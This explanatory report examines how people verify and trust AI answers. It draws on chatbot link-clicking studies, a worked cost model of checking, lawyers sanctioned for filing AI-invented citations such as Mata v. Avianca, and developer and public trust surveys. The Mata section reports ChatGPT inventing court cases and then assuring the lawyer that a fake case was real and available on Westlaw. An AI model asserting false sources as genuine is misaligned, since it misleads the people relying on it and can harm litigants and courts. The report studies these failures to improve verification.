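| Answers for which they opened a link | People |
|---|---|
| None | 189 |
| One | 33 |
| Two | 18 |
| Three | 23 |
| All four | 45 |

That means 61% never opened a link, even though opening one was the only way they could check. In Warren and colleagues' survey, by contrast, reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common ways people said they verified answers. The two studies involved different people, but survey respondents may also have counted a glance at a list of sources as reviewing it. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would click on a source but probably wouldn't check the information if she was in a rush.

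When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Opening links was optional, so part of the difference may be that more careful people chose to open them. The linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, yet 63% of people who opened one when Theta was wrong still got the question wrong. They may have opened the wrong one of the three pages or missed the relevant sentence. People who opened links also spent about a minute longer on each question.

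Links can make an answer more convincing to people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* describes an experiment with a commercial chatbot whose answers came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants also wrote that sources made an answer more credible. Invented references could increase trust in the same way.

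Explanations may reduce checking slightly. People opened links for 25.0% of answers with an explanation and 28.2% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the links or putting them above the explanation. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the chatbot to show the exact passage it had used, so they wouldn't have to search a long page for it. An excerpt is quicker to read, but the software may copy it incorrectly or leave out a qualification in the next sentence.

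The data on links date from 2024, when ChatGPT often gave no sources unless the user asked. People who now see links every day may treat them differently.

### When a better model leaves more errors

Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that people weighed the effort of checking against the benefit they expected. If people judge this well, better models can lead them to check less and so miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

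Suppose Omar runs a small import business and asks a chatbot for customs codes. A wrong code costs him £200. Checking a code takes £4 worth of his time and catches 80% of errors. If a proportion *p* of the codes are wrong, each check saves him an average of *p* × 0.8 × £200 = £160 × *p*. This is more than £4, and so checking is worth doing, if more than 2.5% of the codes are wrong.

| | Older model | Newer model |
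|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average saving from a check | £8.00 | £2.40 |
| Cost of a check | £4.00 | £4.00 |
| Does checking pay? | Yes | No |
| Errors left uncaught | 1% | 1.5% |
| Average cost per code | £6.00 | £3.00 |

With the older model, Omar checks every code and catches four fifths of the errors, leaving 1% of the codes wrong. With the newer one, he sensibly stops checking, so he catches none of the errors. His customs forms end up with 50% more errors than before, even though the newer model makes fewer than a third as many.

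Omar is still better off, because he spends half as much per code. Uncaught errors rise only if the model improves enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, but not enough to make up for the lost checks. A model that got 0.5% of codes wrong would leave fewer errors without checks than the older model did with them. But if the error rate falls from 2.6% to 2.4%, just enough for Omar to stop checking, uncaught errors rise from 0.52% to 2.4%.

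The answer also changes with the stakes. At an error rate of 1.5%, checking pays if a mistake costs more than about £333.

A good confidence label would let Omar check only some of the codes. Suppose the newer model gives him 1,000 codes, of which 15 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 10 of the wrong ones. Checking those 100 costs £400 and catches eight of those ten errors. That leaves seven wrong codes, or 0.7%, and cuts his total cost from £3,000 to £1,800. This hypothetical label separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the models' own probabilities did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. If it marked codes at random, checking them would cost him more than it saved.

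Cheaper checks would also help. If the chatbot showed the relevant line of the official tariff beside each code, and this cut the cost of a check to £2, Omar would again have reason to check every code, and only 0.3% would remain wrong.

Real users don't know the model's error rate. Some might stop checking long before it makes sense to, as the participant with the spliced quotation did after a single check, while others might keep checking out of habit. None of these studies followed the same people as their chatbot improved, so the fall in checking is still a prediction.

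The calculation also assumes that the person who decides whether to check pays for the mistake. If a customer pays the £200 instead, Omar has no financial reason to check, whatever the error rate. Some professions deal with this by requiring their members to check, however rarely the tool is wrong.

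## Lawyers who filed invented citations

In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their claims. Checking whether a cited case exists is also easy. A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, and free websites show which case is printed there. Yet Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 court decisions involving licensed lawyers and material that AI had made up.

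### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in an international treaty. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), by P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in the case, describes what they did next.

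Steven Schwartz did the research. He normally worked in state courts, his firm's research subscription covered few federal cases, and he assumed that ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). The reply made the argument without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT, which tended to guess rather than decline to answer, invented some cases.

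Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database. He also searched for one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and couldn't find it. His testimony leaves some doubt about whether he searched for it before the first filing, but he had certainly done so before he gave the court what he presented as the opinion. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief on 1 March after reading it for style, without looking at any of the cases.

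Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and they listed seven. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several of them, and in April ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* opinion "gibberish". The opinion begins with a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion.

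Screenshots show that Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. In May, Schwartz suggested to the court that this answer had reassured him before he relied on the case. But in June he told the court that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If the June account is true, ChatGPT's answer didn't mislead him. He had already searched for the case, which was a much better check, and had ignored the result.

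On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith because LoDuca had checked nothing, Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had reason to suspect, and both had made misleading statements to the court. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools.

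### What the Charlotin database shows

Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the most widely cited count of such cases. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Some entries record warnings rather than penalties. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

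Most entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes. That would require knowing how many filings each group wrote with AI.

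The fake *Varghese* opinion cites other cases, and its citations include the main kinds of error that courts now see.

| Kind of error | Example from *Varghese* | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, which does not exist | Look up the citation |
| Real name, wrong citation | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a 1996 Supreme Court case, cited as an appeals court decision from 2008 | Look up the citation and compare the names |
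| False quotation | Words that do not appear in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* | Search the real opinion |
| Misrepresented case | *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch*, which does not discuss the bankruptcy rule in question | Read the real opinion |

A quick lookup catches the first two kinds but not the others, which are common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes".

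The database doesn't record who found each error. In *Mata*, the other side's lawyers found the invented citations. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), when the person filing doesn't check, the work falls to opponents, law clerks and judges. Courts have admonished lawyers for missing fake citations in the other side's filings, according to an *ABA Journal* report quoted by Currier (2026).

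### More cases, but not necessarily more errors per filing

A growing count is compatible with a falling error rate. The figures below are invented.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that a court catches | 10% | 40% |
| Cases in the database | 20 | 200 |

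The database grows tenfold here, even though a filing written with AI becomes only a quarter as likely to contain an invented case. Nobody knows the real values of the first four rows, but AI use has clearly risen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts also pay more attention than they used to. A commentator at Above the Law writes that before ChatGPT, lawyers' wrong citations and quotations almost never led to a sanction.

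Dividing the count by all litigation is the opposite mistake. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 known American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. As the article acknowledges, that figure leaves out errors nobody caught. It also includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI, so it doesn't measure how risky an AI-written brief is.

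The count now seems to be falling. Robert reports Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. If AI use and scrutiny have both kept rising, a real fall would be good evidence that errors per filing are falling too.

But recent quarters may still be incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter. If the quarters refer to decision dates, at least 33 of the added cases came from earlier quarters. Decisions also lag behind filings, by almost four months in *Mata*.

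Liu and colleagues measured error rates directly by giving eight ChatGPT models, released between late 2023 and late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checking more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented or mislabelled around 25% of them. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from 2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain more than one bad citation on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that better models won't solve the problem. However, the newest model they tested dates from 2025, so their results don't contradict Charlotin's explanation for the fall in 2026.

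### When the tool is made for lawyers

Schwartz used a general chatbot, but products made for lawyers have also led to errors in court. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. In a passage that Vaquill quotes, the court warned that products from "trusted legal technology providers" can still lead to such errors. Of the 117 American entries that involve lawyers and name a tool, Vaquill found that about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 name a legal product. About four in five entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool, so these numbers can't show which tools are safer.

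A legal product can also lead its users to believe, wrongly, that citations have already been checked. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes fake authorities in eight filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used the AI said she thought, wrongly, that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also mentions hallucinations in prominent firms' filings as late as April 2026.

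In a 2024 study, general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about federal cases. In a later study, commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The products tested in both studies are now out of date.

A newer paper, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states had particular unemployment insurance rules. The answer key came from US Department of Labor lawyers. The table compares Westlaw's and LexisNexis's tools for surveying state laws with STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped build.

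| | Correct answers | Existing rules found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw's tool often reported rules that weren't in the answer key, and Lexis's tool missed most of the rules that were in it. Judging from the figures, the right answer was "yes" only about 40% of the time, so a tool that always answered "no" would have done about as well as Westlaw's.

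The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's 300-character limit forced the researchers to cut the background they gave it. The government lawyers' answer key also missed some rules, and STARA's accuracy rose to 92% once the researchers corrected for this. They corrected only STARA's score, although the other tools may also have found rules missing from the key. The test measured wrong answers about statutes, not invented cases, so its error rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

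Demir tested whether models choose the wrong holding (what a court decided), an error that a lookup misses. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the passage was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six general models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The fixed-choice model Jev did so in 30%, but it chose "none" in 26% of the questions that included the right holding.

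The general models were mostly small, cheap and run on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. The number of wrong citations halved when Demir accepted the best general model's answer only if a model of Jev's kind agreed.

### How courts and firms responded

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, though some of these sums are the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected their filing. As in *Mata*, the lawyers were penalized partly for what they did after the error. People without lawyers often receive lighter penalties, at least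 in New York, where judges have not imposed big fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

Some institutions are also changing their rules. Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI and that its State Bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring people who sign filings to vouch for the citations, quotations and holdings in them. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

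Fake cases can spread further when judges quote them to condemn them. Schwartz's defence lawyers listed three of the invented cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, then caught the mistake. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), LexisNexis is now adding a notice to decisions that mention "unverifiable citations".

Schwartz's firm bought better access to federal cases and arranged training on AI. Lawyers can also use software to check citations. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a free lookup for single citations and a service for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations. Neither tool shows whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

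AI agents can also attempt that, but they make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked agents to find them. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised roughly 120 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 63 and raised 20. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. A carefully written brief would contain fewer errors, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. Some false alarms came from gaps in free databases. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as fake 66% of the 132 genuine citations that were missing from the main database.

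### Did any of this change behaviour?

There is little evidence on whether sanctions deter lawyers from filing invented citations. Liu and colleagues argue that they have not, and quote a court that found "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But they infer this largely from the growing number of cases, which might have grown even faster without sanctions. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, likewise observes that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. The fall in cases in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because better models, more checking and delays in recording cases could also explain it.

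A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those no one had complained about. Researchers could then compare courts that adopted a disclosure or certification rule with courts that didn't, before and after the change. The same method could show whether firms that use citation-checking software cite fewer invented cases.

Individual cases show that a warning sometimes fails. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case and promised not to do it again. He then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. These examples don't show how many other people became more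 careful.

The remedies that might work depend on why people don't check. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel doubted that this was still true by May, but it's a believable explanation for Schwartz's first prompts, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Lawyers can hardly give that explanation now. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a ruling in which a judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".

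People without lawyers may still not know that language models invent citations, and they usually lack access to commercial databases. A clear warning and a free lookup tool could help them. The warning would not help the Alabama lawyer, who already knew, or the lawyers who, according to Liu and colleagues, told courts they had no time to check. A court could make the check harder for these lawyers to skip, for example by having its filing system look up every citation automatically, though gaps in free databases would cause some false alarms.

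State Farm's lawyer apparently knew that someone had to check the citations but believed the software had done it, so she doesn't fit either description. A general warning that AI can invent cases might not have corrected that belief, but a link from each citation to the real opinion would have shown her which cases were missing.

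## Software developers: four years of survey answers on trust

Programmers can check an AI's work by running it, which lawyers can't do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked them every year since 2023 how much they trust AI tools. Much of the steep fall in trust in its 2025 headlines may come from a change in who answered, and the sharp rise in its 2026 headlines comes largely from a new set of answer options.

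### The four surveys

About 90,000 people took part in the 2023 survey, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023). Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reports that, among those who used AI tools or planned to use them, 3% highly trusted the tools' accuracy and 39% somewhat trusted it. Wright (2023), in *Developers*, adds that 27% distrusted it and 31% were undecided.

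More than 65,000 people answered Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, according to Prosus' *New data from Stack Overflow shows widening gap between AI use* (2024). In its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), Stack Overflow asked people how much they "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow, with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". Erin Yepis, the company's senior analyst, said in The Stack Overflow Podcast's *Diving into the results of the 2025 Developer Survey* (2025) that the question had been the same since 2023. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow instead asked how much people "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow and offered different answers.

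| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 90,000 | Over 65,000 | 49,009 | 30,903 |
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Favourable towards AI tools | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% | Question changed |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 31% | 27% | About 22% | No such answer |
| Distrust their accuracy | 27% | 30% | 46% | Question changed |

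Stack Overflow usually gives the 2024 distrust figure as 31%, probably because it rounded the two distrust answers before adding them. Either way, distrust rose by about 15 points in 2025, while AI use rose by 17. Stack Overflow announced the result in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), although the trust series was only three years old.

### Is the 2025 figure 29%, 31% or 33%?

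Stack Overflow has given three different figures for developers' trust in AI in 2025. Its results page supports the figure of 33%. On that page, 32.7% of respondents trusted AI's accuracy, with 3.1% trusting it highly and 29.6% somewhat.

The 29% comes from Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. Those numbers match the "somewhat trust" answers alone, which were 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, so the post seems to have left out the people who trusted AI most. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33% without explaining the difference.

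The 31% appears in the 2026 results as the previous year's figure, but it doesn't match any 2025 total for trust among all respondents. Stack Overflow published 31% for distrust in 2024 and for the use of AI agents in 2025, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

### Code that is almost right

The most common complaint in 2025 was about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", which 66% of respondents had encountered. Another 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. (The blog post swaps these two percentages.)

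Suppose a company gives its customers 30 days to pay, and an AI tool writes code that calculates the due date by adding one calendar month. An invoice dated 10 April correctly gets a due date of 10 May, but one dated 10 May gets 10 June, which is a day late. The code runs without an error message and looks sensible, so a programmer could easily accept it.

The 66% is the share of people who had ever had this problem, so it doesn't measure how often AI code is almost right. It also isn't a hallucination rate, because almost-right code can contain other kinds of errors. The invoice code contains a reasoning error, while other code may call a function that doesn't exist or solve a slightly different problem than the programmer described.

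### Who answered in 2025

In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about using AI, and 61.8% of them, or about 37,600, used it. The question about trust got 37,302 answers, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked it only of current users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust. Only about 26,400 people said they used AI, so thousands of non-users must have answered the trust question too.

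People who avoid AI tools probably trust them less than people who use them. Non-users made up 21.5% of the 2025 respondents. The last column below shows how users must have answered if every non-user distrusted AI.

| | 2024, users | 2025, everyone | 2025, users only, if all non-users distrusted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43.0% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 26.6% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Distrust | 30.4% | 45.7% | 30.8% |

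Under this assumption, users' views hardly changed, but the assumption is extreme because about a quarter of the non-users planned to start using AI soon. If 70% of non-users distrusted AI and 10% trusted it, distrust among users would have risen from 30% to 39% and trust would have fallen from 43% to 39%. That would still be a real change, but much smaller than the one Stack Overflow announced.

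The share with an unfavourable view of AI tools made a similar jump, from 6.4% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025. But the 2024 question seems to have gone only to people who used AI tools or planned to, while the 2025 respondents included the 16.2% who neither used them nor planned to.

There is also evidence that AI users themselves came to view it less favourably. In 2026, only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question said they were unsure or did not use AI. About as many people answered the question on attitudes, so most of them were probably users too. Of these respondents, 21.5% were unfavourable, more than three times the 2024 figure. In the 2025 Solidity developer survey, which covers people who program in a language for blockchain contracts, 88% of the 1,095 respondents used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so non-users can't account for most of that distrust.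 These developers may be unusually cautious, though, because mistakes in such contracts can directly lose money.

Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, so anyone can recalculate the 2025 figures for users alone. That would be a much better comparison with 2024 than the one in the headlines.

### Other explanations for the fall

On the podcast, host Ryan Donovan suggested that people trust AI less the more they use it, and Yepis called this a good hypothesis. The complaints about almost-right code fit it, since people who use AI more see more of its errors. But frequent users tend to be more positive than occasional ones. In a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. The hypothesis could still be right, because people who lose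 trust may use AI less. Testing it would require following the same developers over time, but Stack Overflow surveys whoever responds each year.

The share of AI users who trust it can fall even if nobody changes their mind, because later users may be less keen than earlier ones, especially if their employers want them to use it. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI and 43% of them trust it. If 17 more start using it and only 20% of these trust it, trust among users falls from 43% to 38%.

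Trust may have fallen partly because a different mix of people now answers the survey. The number of respondents has dropped by about two thirds since 2023. Stack Overflow (2025) recruits mainly through its own website, newsletters and social media, and acknowledges that highly engaged users are more likely to notice its invitations. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site may never see the survey, which would leave sceptics overrepresented. The mix of countries could also matter, since 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools in 2025, compared with 22% in Germany. But about 30% of the whole sample would have to switch from India's level of trust to Germany's to lower the average by 10 points, so a change in countries probably explains only a little of the fall.

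Developers may have given newer tools harder work and seen more failures as a result. In 2024, 36% of respondents said that AI tools handled complex tasks well. Only 30% said so in 2025, but 17% chose a new answer for people who didn't know or didn't use AI for such tasks. Excluding that group, the 2025 figure is again about 36%, and the share who thought AI was bad at complex tasks rose modestly, from 43% to 48%. Developers may also have counted harder tasks as "complex" by 2025, which the survey results wouldn't show.

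The 2024 survey results already list a neutral answer, which 26.6% of respondents chose. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer and that this redistributed the responses.

### Google's survey went the other way

DORA, Google's research programme on software development, also surveys developers every year. According to TechTarget (2025), the share with little or no trust in AI output fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while AI use rose from 76% to 90%. Stack Overflow, by contrast, reported a sharp rise in distrust over the same period.

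The share of respondents who trusted AI at least "somewhat" rose by about 9 points, from about 61% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. TechTarget also reports the 70%, but compares it with 87.9% in 2024, which makes trust appear to have fallen sharply. The 87.9% must include people who trusted AI only "a little", because adding it to the 39.2% who had little or no trust gives far more than 100%.

DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) includes a question about how much people had trusted "the quality of AI-generated output at work" in the last three months, with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". The rise is meaningful only if DORA used the same question and answers in 2024, which the 2025 list doesn't establish. DORA's middle answer is "somewhat", while Stack Overflow's was neutral, so DORA's 70% and Stack Overflow's 33% don't measure the same thing. DORA asks separately how much people have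 relied on AI, which makes its survey more useful for comparing trust with reported use.

### From 33% to 87%

Stack Overflow's 2026 results describe "a huge increase" in trust, with more than 87% of respondents having some trust in AI output. These were the answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
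| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all four answers that express any trust, including trust only for low-risk tasks and trust only when checking is easy. The 2025 question had two answers for trust, two for distrust and a neutral one.

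Suppose Priya finds mistakes in a third of the code her AI tool writes, but her tests catch most of them within seconds. In 2025 she might have answered that she somewhat distrusted the tool's accuracy. In 2026 she would probably answer that she trusts output she can easily verify. Stack Overflow would count her as distrusting AI in 2025 and trusting it in 2026, even though neither she nor the tool had changed.

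No combination of the 2026 answers corresponds to highly or somewhat trusting AI's accuracy, so none can be validly compared with the earlier 33%. The result also depends on which answers count as trust. If trust means trusting AI for many tasks, the 2026 figure is 22.9%, which someone could report as a fall from 33%. If it means trusting AI even for important decisions, the figure is 6.6%.

The respondents and the tools changed too. The 2026 question reached fewer non-users, and it covered agents, which many more developers now use. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% used agents daily in an April 2026 survey, up from 14% in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so the group counted as professionals is slightly different.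 A proper comparison of the two years would have required asking some of the 2026 respondents the old question.

### Trust that depends on checking

In 2026, four in five respondents chose one of the three answers that limit their trust to certain conditions or tasks. This is close to what Lee and See recommended, which is trust in a particular function. A scale from trust to distrust would not have recorded these conditions.

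Stack Overflow says the largest group trusts AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but this merges two separate answers. The 48% in this group chose the answer about verification, which doesn't mention risk. A developer might trust AI with important code that she had good tests for, but not with a minor question she couldn't check. Respondents could choose only one answer, so the results don't show how many people apply both conditions.

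If Priya says she trusts output "when I can easily verify" it, she might mean that she accepts code without checking because she knows she could check, or that she accepts it only after it passes her tests. In the second case she is relying mostly on the tests. The survey doesn't distinguish these habits, and people sometimes overstate how much they check. In the same survey, 93% rated it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment most people never opened a source link.

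Developers' reported uses of AI are roughly consistent with their stated conditions. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% use it to debug. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, where a mistake can reach customers at once. But company rules could also produce this pattern, and most programmers probably spend more time writing code than running production systems.

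### What running the code reveals

Developers get feedback that most chatbot users lack. If code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program usually stops with an error within seconds. A test can compare the program's result with a known correct one, much as Jones and colleagues told some participants the right answer after each conversation. Developers therefore have a better chance than most people of learning which tasks their tools do well. But none of these surveys recorded how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show whether developers' trust matches its accuracy.

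The feedback is also incomplete. Google Cloud (2025), summarizing DORA's findings, warns that AI can make software less stable when teams produce more changes without strong automated testing and fast feedback. Tests reveal only the failures someone thought to test for, so the invoice code would pass if Priya tested it only with the April date. An AI tool that misunderstood the task may also write tests containing the same misunderstanding.

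## Public surveys: whether trust in AI answers is rising or falling

Most people who ask a chatbot about news or health can't check its answers the way developers can test its code. National surveys show that more people use chatbots every year. They also report many low or falling trust figures, but most of these concern AI companies, government regulation or AI's effect on society. Few surveys have repeatedly measured trust in the answers themselves, and their results don't make clear whether that trust is rising or falling.

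### Four things a headline can call trust

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots and that views of AI lean negative. The negative results are about matters other than trust in AI's answers, so they do not show that this trust is falling.

| What people judged | Result |
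|---|---|
| AI's effect on society over the next 20 years | 40% expect it to be negative, 16% positive |
| Whether US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% are not confident |
| Whether the government will regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Whether chatbots help or hurt how informed they are | About 30% say they help, 5% say they hurt |

The last row is the only positive result and the only one that comes close to a judgment of the answers. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users must think that chatbots keep them better informed. That isn't a measure of trust, because people can feel well informed by wrong answers.

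The same person can hold all four views. Grace might believe what a chatbot tells her about removing a wine stain, while suspecting that the company behind it misuses her data, that Congress will never control AI, and that AI will take her nephew's job. She could become more worried about her nephew's job without trusting the chatbot's answers any less.

Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots, but also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Among them, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect harm, compared with 23% and 35% of people aged 65 and over.

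Confidence in regulation is even less connected to the quality of answers. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Among Democrats it rose by 20 points, to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which explains this pattern much better than any change in chatbots' behavior.

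In an earlier survey, *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024), most people who had used AI to get information also said they trusted its answers. But the share of the public who trusted the news media to use AI responsibly ranged from 12% in Britain to 30% in Argentina and the United States.

Even the 49% for chatbot use isn't strictly comparable with earlier years. Until 2026, Pew asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The new figure is for people who say they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have counted as a user before but might not now, so the new wording probably makes growth look smaller than it was.

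### From 9% to 75% in one year

Surveys that do ask about answers give wildly different results. These figures all date from 2026.

| Share who trust | Who answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | US adults | Whether information from AI is reliable and factual |
| 20% | Adults in dozens of countries | News from AI chatbots |
| 44% | The chatbot users among them | News from AI chatbots |
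| 72% | People in nine countries who used AI for news | What the AI gave them |
| 75% | People in nine countries who used AI for factual questions | What the AI gave them |

The 9% comes from a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Torres (2026), in *State of the Facts 2026*, counts only people who were "extremely" or "very" confident. Another 49% were not very or not at all confident, which leaves about 42% in between. Many of them would probably have chosen "somewhat trust" in a survey that offered it, and so been counted as trusting AI. Torres also says the question covered "AI, chatbots, or search results", so some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary search results.

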